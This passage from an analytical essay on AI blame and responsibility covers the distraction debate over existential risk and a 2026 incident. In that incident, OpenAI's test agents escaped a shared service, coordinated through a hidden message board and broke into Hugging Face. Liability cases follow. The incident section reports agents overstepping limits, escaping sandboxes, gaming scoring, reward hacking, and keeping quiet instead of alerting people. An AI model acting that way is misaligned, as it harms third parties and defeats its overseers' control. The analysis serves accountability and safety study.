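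As evidence of influence on politicians, Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy. In 2022 the programme placed a fellow in the office of Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four US senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access to an influential office. To show that the access diverted attention, Loi and colleagues would need an example of something the senator dropped or postponed because of it.

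### Testing distraction on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the attention claim on the public. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

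Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

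Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If stories about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, participants who read such stories should give those harms lower ratings.

The table shows the effects of reading about existential risk. The adjusted P-value indicates how surprising a result would be if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

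| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
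| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, so participants were evidently paying attention. Only one of the seven results for immediate harm is negative. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk even thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

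In the article's second experiment, stories about existential risk lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after the correction. In the third experiment, which had more participants, the stories raised the rating slightly. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way for that result. A true drop of 0.42 is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans, but a drop of about 0.1 is still possible.

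Hoes and Gilardi say, fairly, that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In a press release from their employer, the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says the experiments show it "simply is not true" that existential risks distract from immediate harms.

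That conclusion is too broad, because participants who rate risks separately can give both extinction and bias nine out of ten, while editors and legislators have to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to an editor's choice, but they discuss only the separate ratings in detail. They measured the effect of five headlines in a single survey, while critics are worried about years of coverage.

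### Searches, grants and summits

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported. It points out that attention to immediate harms has not fallen, and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk. It relies partly on a late 2023 analysis whose author works in AI governance and acknowledges being closer to the people worried about extinction than to those focused on current harms. Someone from that side has a reason to want the claim that existential risk draws attention away from current harms to be false, just as AlgorithmWatch, which works on current harms, has a reason to want it to be true. But the 2023 analysis at least looked for evidence that could have supported either side.

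Some of the evidence came from Google searches. Interest in existential risk from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, and searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and several organisations that work on present harms were higher in the months after than in the months before. Because searches for everything to do with AI were rising, the analyst also used a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. Most of the remaining effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat fewer searches for "copyright" and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The analyst admitted that the model's assumptions were probably wrong and that the evidence was weak.

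Even perfect data on searches or public opinion would show little about the people who set agendas. In September 2023, for example, the British government disbanded an independent advisory board on AI ethics without announcing it, while building up a new taskforce on the most advanced AI models under a technology investor who had warned of "God-like AI". At its international AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. More than a hundred organisations signed an open letter objecting to industry's dominance of such discussions. British voters could have remained just as worried about biased software without affecting the summit's programme.

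The summit's organisers replied that a global meeting should discuss global dangers and that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This is reasonable if those bodies had the time and staff. US President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit began, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. The founder of the Algorithmic Justice League called it "quite comprehensive". So concern about existential risk may have crowded out present harms at the summit but not in policy generally.

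Freire and colleagues similarly think that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that individuals are easily distracted, but that they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A researcher could test this by counting the hours of parliamentary hearings spent on each kind of risk before and after spring 2023, and comparing the change with what happened in countries where politicians took less interest in extinction.

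Funding is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that foundations give $10 million a year to research on biased software and nothing to research on controlling AI, and a new donor then gives $40 million to the latter. Bias research's share of the money falls from all of it to a fifth, but it still has its $10 million. It has lost something only if the donor would otherwise have given it part of the $40 million, or if the donor's example later persuades the foundations to switch. Bias research could also lose out even if its funding grew to $12 million, because it might have grown to $15 million without the competition.

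The grants that the 2023 analyst collected have this problem. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to DAIR also grew, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. The alarm about extinction had not left these organisations short of money. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have been responding to an earlier mood. A few grants to prominent organisations also don't show how smaller ones were doing.

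If Open Philanthropy's staff had never worried about uncontrolled AI, they might well have spent the $336 million on malaria or on preventing pandemics, in which case research on biased software would not have received more money. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar and has long recommended ones that hand out malaria nets.

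## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the dispute over who did it

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, copied four private collections of code and took credentials for its cloud accounts and messaging platform. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that they were involved.

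Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of which were far too long for a person to read.

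The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

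### When it began

OpenAI's account begins on 8 May, when an agent trying to reach the internet left a stray file on a shared internal service. But a table at the end of its report lists a stray file from 20 April. Neither file was a message, so the best date for the start of the coordination is 12 May, the date of the first known request to other agents. The break-in at Hugging Face began two months later.

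| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote the first known stray file to the shared service | – |
| 12 May | Posted the first known request for help | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet and created files on Hugging Face with credentials that users had left exposed | Around this time, a team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Received an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
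| 4–7 July | Crashed the service through heavy use | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | – |
| 10 July | Found 14 more exposed Hugging Face credentials | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 17 July | – | Asked Hugging Face, which had just disclosed the attack, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
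| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters | Received an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and made it public |

OpenAI has found no evidence that the files of 26 May were connected to the July attack, but the files show that agents had been using other people's Hugging Face accounts for weeks before the attack.

The choice of starting date affects who seems to have caused the attack. A story that starts on 8 July is about agents that surprised everyone and were inside another company within days, while one that starts in May is about OpenAI having six weeks of warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) starts in May, and could do so without describing the agents any differently.

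### What people decided

People at OpenAI made at least six decisions that contributed to the attack. The two reports contain enough detail to make a reasonable guess, though not a certain one, about what would have happened if each decision had been different.

- OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Its filters against hacking would probably have blocked much of the attack, but they would also have defeated the purpose of a test of how well the models could hack. OpenAI could more easily have kept the standing instructions that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it found that its product software and instructions could make agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. With tens of thousands of agents running, a few might still have tried.
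- OpenAI set tasks that no model had ever solved. There were 198 of them, or 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Without them, far fewer agents would have gone looking for ways to cheat. But the agents that left notes in May had been stuck on other tasks, which needed files they could not reach, so removing the 198 might only have delayed the trouble.
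- OpenAI let the agents install software through a shared service that could itself reach the internet. The agents used this service both to exchange messages and to get out. Separate copies of it with no internet connection would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI didn't know about the flaws that let the agents out in July, but it did know that agents had taken over the service once already.
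- OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning. It had software that reads what a model writes while working out what to do and flags dangerous plans, but it did not run this software on these tests. OpenAI believes that its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That would have helped only if they had acted on the alert, and in June the staff on duty had received an alert and let the run continue.
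- OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. If it had first found out what the agents were using the message board for, this attack would almost certainly not have happened. The same model might still have caused a different one later.
- OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It also rewarded some cheating during training without noticing. One agent had to recreate a hidden program, found a way to copy the original and received a high reward for it. Better training might have prevented the attack, but it is hard to know which changes would have been enough, and the outside investigation did not cover the question.

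People outside OpenAI contributed too. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials where anyone could find them, and there were undiscovered flaws in both Hugging Face's systems and the shared service, which another company had developed. The agents could not have taken the same route if any of this had been different. But few people would blame a user who was careless with their credentials for what OpenAI's agents did with them, so showing that a decision was necessary for the attack doesn't show that the person who made it deserves blame.

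OpenAI's decision to restart the tests is different because its staff had already found, on 5 July, that agents had created their own administrator account and installed software that could run commands. The staff closed the route the agents had used and removed the shared credentials, but within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way onto the internet. The staff had repaired a server without asking what the agents were trying to do with it. An engineer who had asked would have expected them to try again, which is a practical reason to talk about what agents are trying to do, whoever is to blame.

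### What the agents chose

"Chose" here describes what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, and doesn't imply that they have minds.

- They cheated instead of giving up. Their instructions told them to use only the flaw named in the task and warned that they would fail if they got the flag another way. If they had stopped when a task seemed impossible, there would have been no attack.
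- They worked together. Within hours of the first message on the July board, more than 50 agents were using it. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent could have. But one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first way to extract secret information from Hugging Face's servers. Without coordination, the attack would have been much smaller, but there might still have been one.
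- They picked Hugging Face, because they thought it might hold material about the test. A different choice would probably have meant a different victim. Two days earlier, agents had already broken into a program that somebody else was running on Modal, a cloud computing company.
- They carried on after recognising that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. But more than 90% of the agents that were already active on the board joined in, and a handful of refusals made little difference.
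- They didn't tell anyone. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. A single warning on 11 July could have ended the attack early if somebody had read it and acted.

The agents also misunderstood how they would be scored, which explains much of what they did. Within hours of starting the July board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, and they could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not include, so the attack did not improve their scores.

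In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the test solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

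How to prevent another attack depends on what the agents were looking for. If they were looking for solutions, OpenAI should make sure that agents can't access any. If they were trying to find out how the scoring worked, hiding the solutions would have achieved little, and explaining the scoring to them might have been safer.

Misleading agent wording can also make a system sound more innocent than it is. In July, Fortune (2026) ran a section headed "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", which quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Transcripts later showed that many of the agents had described the attack as outside what they were allowed to do, and one had called it "arguably unauthorized". The employee may have been right that the agents did not want to cause damage, but "just completing a task" misdescribes them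 as badly as calling them evil robots would. It also favors OpenAI, because an agent that knowingly breaks rules suggests a worse failure of training than one that doesn't know them.

The agents got around barriers using methods nobody had asked for, which counts against the misdescription claim in this case. Their behavior is also hard to reconcile with Higgins' statement that AI cannot take independent actions, unless "independent" requires more than picking a target and a method that no person suggested. One well-documented case is enough to disprove a statement about what AI can never do, but it doesn't show how often agents behave this way, especially since OpenAI had relaxed safeguards to test how much hacking its models could do. The case also can't test the blame claim, because nobody has compared what people conclude from different versions of this story.

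The critics can still use the two lists to show that changing the agents' choices would have required different decisions by people. To make agents give up on impossible tasks, for example, OpenAI would have had to train or instruct them differently. A report that describes only the agents' choices therefore leaves out everything anyone could have done about them.

### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI titled its July statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title doesn't describe AI as an agent, but readers couldn't tell from it that OpenAI's software had broken into Hugging Face's servers.

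Further down, OpenAI said that its own models were behind the attack and that it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests. The models are the subject of nearly every sentence about the attack itself. They "identified and chained vulnerabilities" and were "hyperfocused" on the test. OpenAI's staff appear mainly when discovering, disclosing or fixing something. OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity "internally". That was true of the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the attack on its servers, and announced it three days before OpenAI received its alert.

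The July statement did not mention the warnings from May, June and early July. OpenAI was still investigating, so the people who wrote the statement may not have known about all of them. But staff had opened a security incident on 5 July after finding that agents had taken over the shared service. Mentioning this would have made the attack look much less surprising.

OpenAI was more direct in August, when it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that "this incident should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed to it. In the same post, OpenAI described the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". That description is accurate, and OpenAI wasn't denying responsibility by using it, since the post also listed the missing safeguards.

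In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same date it wrote that they "should have". "Should have" admits a failure rather than just a missed opportunity. Neither sentence describes the AI as acting, so someone checking only for wording that does would miss the difference.

OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. People who use this phrase want others to take the danger seriously, but it fits poorly because a warning shot is meant to miss and this attack hit Hugging Face.

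The outside investigation could have done more to balance OpenAI's account of its own conduct. The investigators set out to answer seven questions, mostly about which models were involved and what the agents did, thought and said to one another. None was about who had decided to relax the safeguards or restart the tests. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. The agreed terms also left out how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI investigated the attack.

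Wijk and colleagues were open about these limits. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing for the analysis. They acknowledged that some of their wording and redactions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their conclusions. METR also had its own reasons for concentrating on the agents. It had already published a proposal for investigating AI behaviour after incidents, and six of the seven questions closely resembled questions in that proposal.

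Outsiders have examined what the agents did in great detail, but nearly everything the public knows about what people did comes from OpenAI. The company has not said why the staff on duty on 27 June thought the run could continue, or who approved the restart on 7 July. Answers to those questions would help critics identify who was responsible more than changing the verbs used to describe the attack would.

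Blaming only the staff on duty would also be a mistake. They could easily become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a test that other people designed and for monitoring that other people decided not to use. OpenAI has since written that it needs clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the rules in June were not clear.

### Whether the agents "went rogue"

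Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects the "rogue" story. In an interview summarised by the AI Now Institute, where she works, she said that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack. She called it a "convenient framing" for OpenAI to claim that its models have autonomy or intent, because this lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look unstoppable.

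Khlaaf's point about engineering is well supported. Thousands of agents shared the same credentials for a service connected to the internet, and OpenAI now says that basics such as limited permissions and strong separation matter as much as ever. Her claim that the models' autonomy doesn't exist is much weaker, at least if autonomy means choosing what to do without instructions. Her engineering point doesn't depend on that claim, because autonomy would only make the missing precautions harder to excuse.

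The writer Eryk Salvaggio makes a similar argument at greater length in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests. He says that OpenAI turned off the safety mechanisms, gave the agents impossible tasks with no way to quit, and left a door open. He thinks "off leash" describes such agents better than "rogue". He uses the term "system from nowhere" for stories that mention only the technology, because they leave out the people who designed it.

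Salvaggio exaggerates when he writes that OpenAI turned off *all* the safety mechanisms and didn't even monitor the agents. OpenAI kept some restrictions on their network access, and its security software raised alerts in June and July. But he accepts that no person ordered an attack on Hugging Face. He argues that anyone who trains a model to find security flaws should expect it to find them, and should prepare for that. OpenAI would find this hard to dispute, since it was running the test to learn how good its models were at finding such flaws.

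Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, was also wary of the word. He told Live Science that people had created a test that rewarded success, had relaxed some of the controls and had underestimated how the model might succeed. He did not think the models had developed their own agenda.

About ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Buckley in *Going rogue*. He had few objections to Buckley's facts but thought it deeply misleading to say that the models "didn't go rogue". He compared the models to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys the world to make more of them. It never abandons its assigned goal, and it is dangerous because it pursues that goal single-mindedly. Häggström argued that if an AI like that hasn't gone rogue, it is no comfort to hear that OpenAI's models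 hadn't either.

This is a good answer to anyone who is reassured by "it was only doing its task." People who work on the control problem have warned for years that a system could do terrible things while pursuing an ordinary goal, as Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot illustrates. In this case, agents trying to pass a test broke into another company's servers.

However, the August reports complicate both Häggström's comparison and Buckley's description. Many agents stopped pursuing their own scores and did group work that could not help them, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One reluctant agent reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." A paperclip maximiser would not give up its own paperclips so that another agent could make some. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals among the causes of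 the attack, so something like a new agenda developed, though it grew out of the assigned one.

The attack was also much milder than the problem in the thought experiment, because people could still stop the agents. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and OpenAI shut down the tests and later the research model. The attack is good evidence for the part of the control problem about AI systems using means that nobody intended. It is weaker evidence for the part about systems that nobody can correct, although OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its agents had done.

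Critics and defenders could probably both accept the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face", from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The phrase identifies OpenAI as the attacker without suggesting that anyone there intended the attack, though "accidental" may be too generous after so many warnings.

### Whether it was advertising

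Khlaaf's suspicion that the story helps OpenAI sell its models has some basis in the company's own statements. In July, OpenAI described the attack as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and included a chart comparing its models with others on long hacking exercises. It announced that it had brought Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, into its trusted access programme, which lets selected organisations use its models' hacking skills for defence, and encouraged other defenders to apply.

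According to Häggström, the robotics professor Hedvig Kjellström suggested to the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter that the whole incident might have been a publicity stunt. Häggström called this clearly wrong and worried that some people would rather believe it was all a lie than accept that an AI agent had acted outside its users' intentions.

The order of events makes a stunt very unlikely. Hugging Face discovered and announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI learned of its role partly by asking Hugging Face about credentials it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. To stage the attack, OpenAI would also have had to let its agents take over one of its own research clusters on 19 July.

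But a company can use a real accident as advertising. A car maker whose prototype crashes through a wall might apologise for the damage and mention how strong the bumper is. Readers can discount the part about the bumper and still want to know why the car hit the wall. Dismissing the whole event as marketing helps the company avoid scrutiny, because it implies that no safeguards really failed and there is nothing to investigate.

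### The word "civilizations"

After the August reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel blamed the attack on "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". Salvaggio quotes this as an example of how badly people misunderstood the attack. He objects that the 1,200 agents were one model run 1,200 times. There were in fact two models, but nearly all of the agents were copies of one. Salvaggio prefers to call them a "stochastic flock", after the "stochastic parrots" of the 2021 paper on language models. He writes that a thousand copies of a model may all just make the same mistake.

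Patel's word has some basis. The agents divided up work and gave one another orders. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents developed conventions for asking others to hold off and for vetoing plans, and 19 of them posted keys for signing messages so that others could check who had sent them. One agent asked the others for permission to email a dataset's owner, and another vetoed the email as manipulative. Patel may also have been counting successive groups of agents. OpenAI erased the first board when it rebuilt the service in early July, a second group formed on 8 July, and later agents found what the second group had left and continued from there.

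The word "civilization" is misleading in other ways, though, because it suggests many different members and a long history. The main July board was busy for about four days, and activity fell sharply when many agents stopped running at the same time. Agents also got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and confidently predicted events that did not happen. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI system they used for their analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

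The first message on the July board was so cryptic that it is hard to see how anyone could have understood it, yet other agents did so immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may have been because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, which fits Salvaggio's point about copies. But Salvaggio's description of the agents as a flock doesn't make them less dangerous. If every copy tends to have the same bad idea, a company that starts tens of thousands of them should expect hundreds to act on it. OpenAI's decision therefore looks more worrying if the agents were a flock than if they were a civilization, because nobody plans for a civilization to appear on a server, but a company can easily estimate how many copies might misbehave.

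The most misleading word in Patel's phrase "secret civilization" is "secret". A team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, the staff who responded to the alert recognised that agents had improvised one. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the next incident, on 5 July, were not aware of the board's existence or importance. So the board was a secret from some people at OpenAI because others hadn't told them about it, or hadn't made clear why it mattered. Patel's phrase presents this failure of communication as an achievement of the agents, which is what critics of agent wording object to.

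### What OpenAI did next

Even if agent wording gave OpenAI an excuse to do nothing, the company acted. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI said that this had come at significant cost and had delayed its research.

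OpenAI also changed the decisions that had contributed to the attack. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests where they use tools. When staff receive one of the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff might have responded differently to the alert of 27 June. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken and to teach them not to trust instructions from unauthorised sources.

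Some of these changes depended on describing the agents as having goals and beliefs. An engineer who knew only that a server had a security flaw would fix the flaw, as OpenAI's staff did on 5 July. She would also need to think about what the agents had been trying to do, and why they had believed the messages, to see a reason to reward them for giving up or teach them to distrust one another. According to OpenAI, its description of the agents' goals led it to change its own conduct.

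That qualification matters because the company is the main source for what it has done. The changes also came after the attack, and the warnings in May and June had not been enough to prompt them. The pause doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted blame, either. Its agents had just taken over one of its own research clusters, so it had good reason to stop training out of self-interest alone.

OpenAI also spread the responsibility in a way unrelated to agent wording, by writing that the lessons extend to the whole AI industry and that other developers' models will soon be equally capable. This is probably true, and Häggström notes that Anthropic, a competitor, had just admitted to three similar incidents. But it is the problem of many hands again, because the company that restarted the tests can accept a failure more easily if the whole industry shares it.

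OpenAI has been only partly accountable for the attack. It has explained a great deal, but not why its staff made some of the most important decisions. It has accepted some blame in general terms, helped Hugging Face investigate the attack, and given the company access to models for defence. Neither of its August documents mentions compensation for Hugging Face or consequences for anyone at OpenAI.

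## Courts, inquiries and laws on who answers for AI harm

The liability claim is that describing AI as an agent helps companies and states escape the consequences of harm. Courts and official inquiries are good places to test it because they have to decide who pays, who loses a job and who goes to prison. Two of the best-known cases show how people avoid responsibility for automated systems when fear of uncontrolled AI plays no part.

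### A safety driver in Arizona and a welfare agency in Australia

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake, but she looked up only about a second before the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of how she had been moving whenever the label changed. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid false alarms, and had disabled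 the Volvo's own automatic braking while their system was driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

The investigators gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and said her phone had distracted her. They listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's choice of where to cross. Prosecutors had already decided they had no basis to charge Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family.

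Vasquez was in much the same position as the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones. Prosecutors could put her there with an ordinary story about a careless person, without anyone calling the car an agent. The investigators' detailed account of what the software did is also the best evidence against Uber, because each flaw in the software traces back to a company decision. Uber would have looked better if the investigators had written only about Vasquez.

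The Australian case involves a government and much simpler technology. From 2015, the government's welfare agency, now Services Australia, used software to compare the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals, so the software spread each total evenly over the year. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, the software would count A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. The agency would then ask her to repay benefits she had been entitled to. To avoid repaying them, she would have to prove what she had earned, perhaps with payslips from years before.

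Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this method did not fit the law, but ministers and officials went ahead. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Taxpayers funded the refunds and compensation. A Royal Commission, an independent inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denied. In a sealed chapter, it referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left.

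Critics called the scheme Robodebt. That name makes a robot the doer, but it did not protect the ministers. The official name, the Online Compliance Intervention, mentions neither a machine nor a minister and gives no hint that anyone might receive a false debt. Officials also drew a lesson about people from the scheme. AAP's *Govt agencies urged to consider the cost of AI failures* reports that Sarah Bendall, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, told an inquiry into government use of AI that computer estimates of debts and incomes had already done harm. She wanted every agency to consider the case of Services Australia before using the technology.

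### What Air Canada argued

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said nobody could apply after travelling. Moffatt flew at full price and applied in time, but the airline refused. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered him a $200 coupon, but he took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and won $812.02, including interest and fees.

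According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that *in effect* Air Canada was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". A BBC article then presented his paraphrase as the airline's own words. Many people also know the case as one in which the airline itself claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

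The argument Air Canada actually made was broader and in some ways odder, because it would have excused the airline for anything its human staff told a customer on the telephone. Nothing in the decision suggests that the airline described the chatbot as clever, unpredictable or out of control. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

Rivers didn't need to know how the chatbot worked. He wrote that it was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

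Air Canada tried to disown what its AI system had told a customer, and it lost. But the dispute was over a few hundred dollars, neither side had a lawyer, and other courts do not have to follow the tribunal's decisions. The case was also easy, because companies have always had to stand behind what they tell customers. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and a company defending itself over an attack like that would have better arguments than Air Canada's.

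### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has tried to remove one of those arguments in advance. Under its law AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the harm they are being sued over.

Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, said when the governor signed it that AI had already "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes the remark in a statement about holding people accountable. At least one politician, then, has described AI as the doer while making companies answer for harm.

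The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), written by the legislature's own staff, told senators that there were "no examples of defendants successfully utilizing such defenses". The only attempt it described was Air Canada's, which it took from the BBC article. Baker Botts, a law firm, also writes that some AI developers have *attempted* the defence. This is fairly strong evidence against the liability claim in the courts, though the argument may still have helped a company to settle cheaply or discouraged someone from suing. The Senate's Appropriations Committee thought that removing the defence might improve plaintiffs' chances and lead more people to sue, which would make little sense if the defence had been worthless.

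The ban is narrow. Suppose a care home uses an AI agent to order medicines, the agent orders the wrong strength, and a resident falls ill. Her family sues the developer, which may no longer argue that the agent made the choice by itself. It may still argue any of the following:

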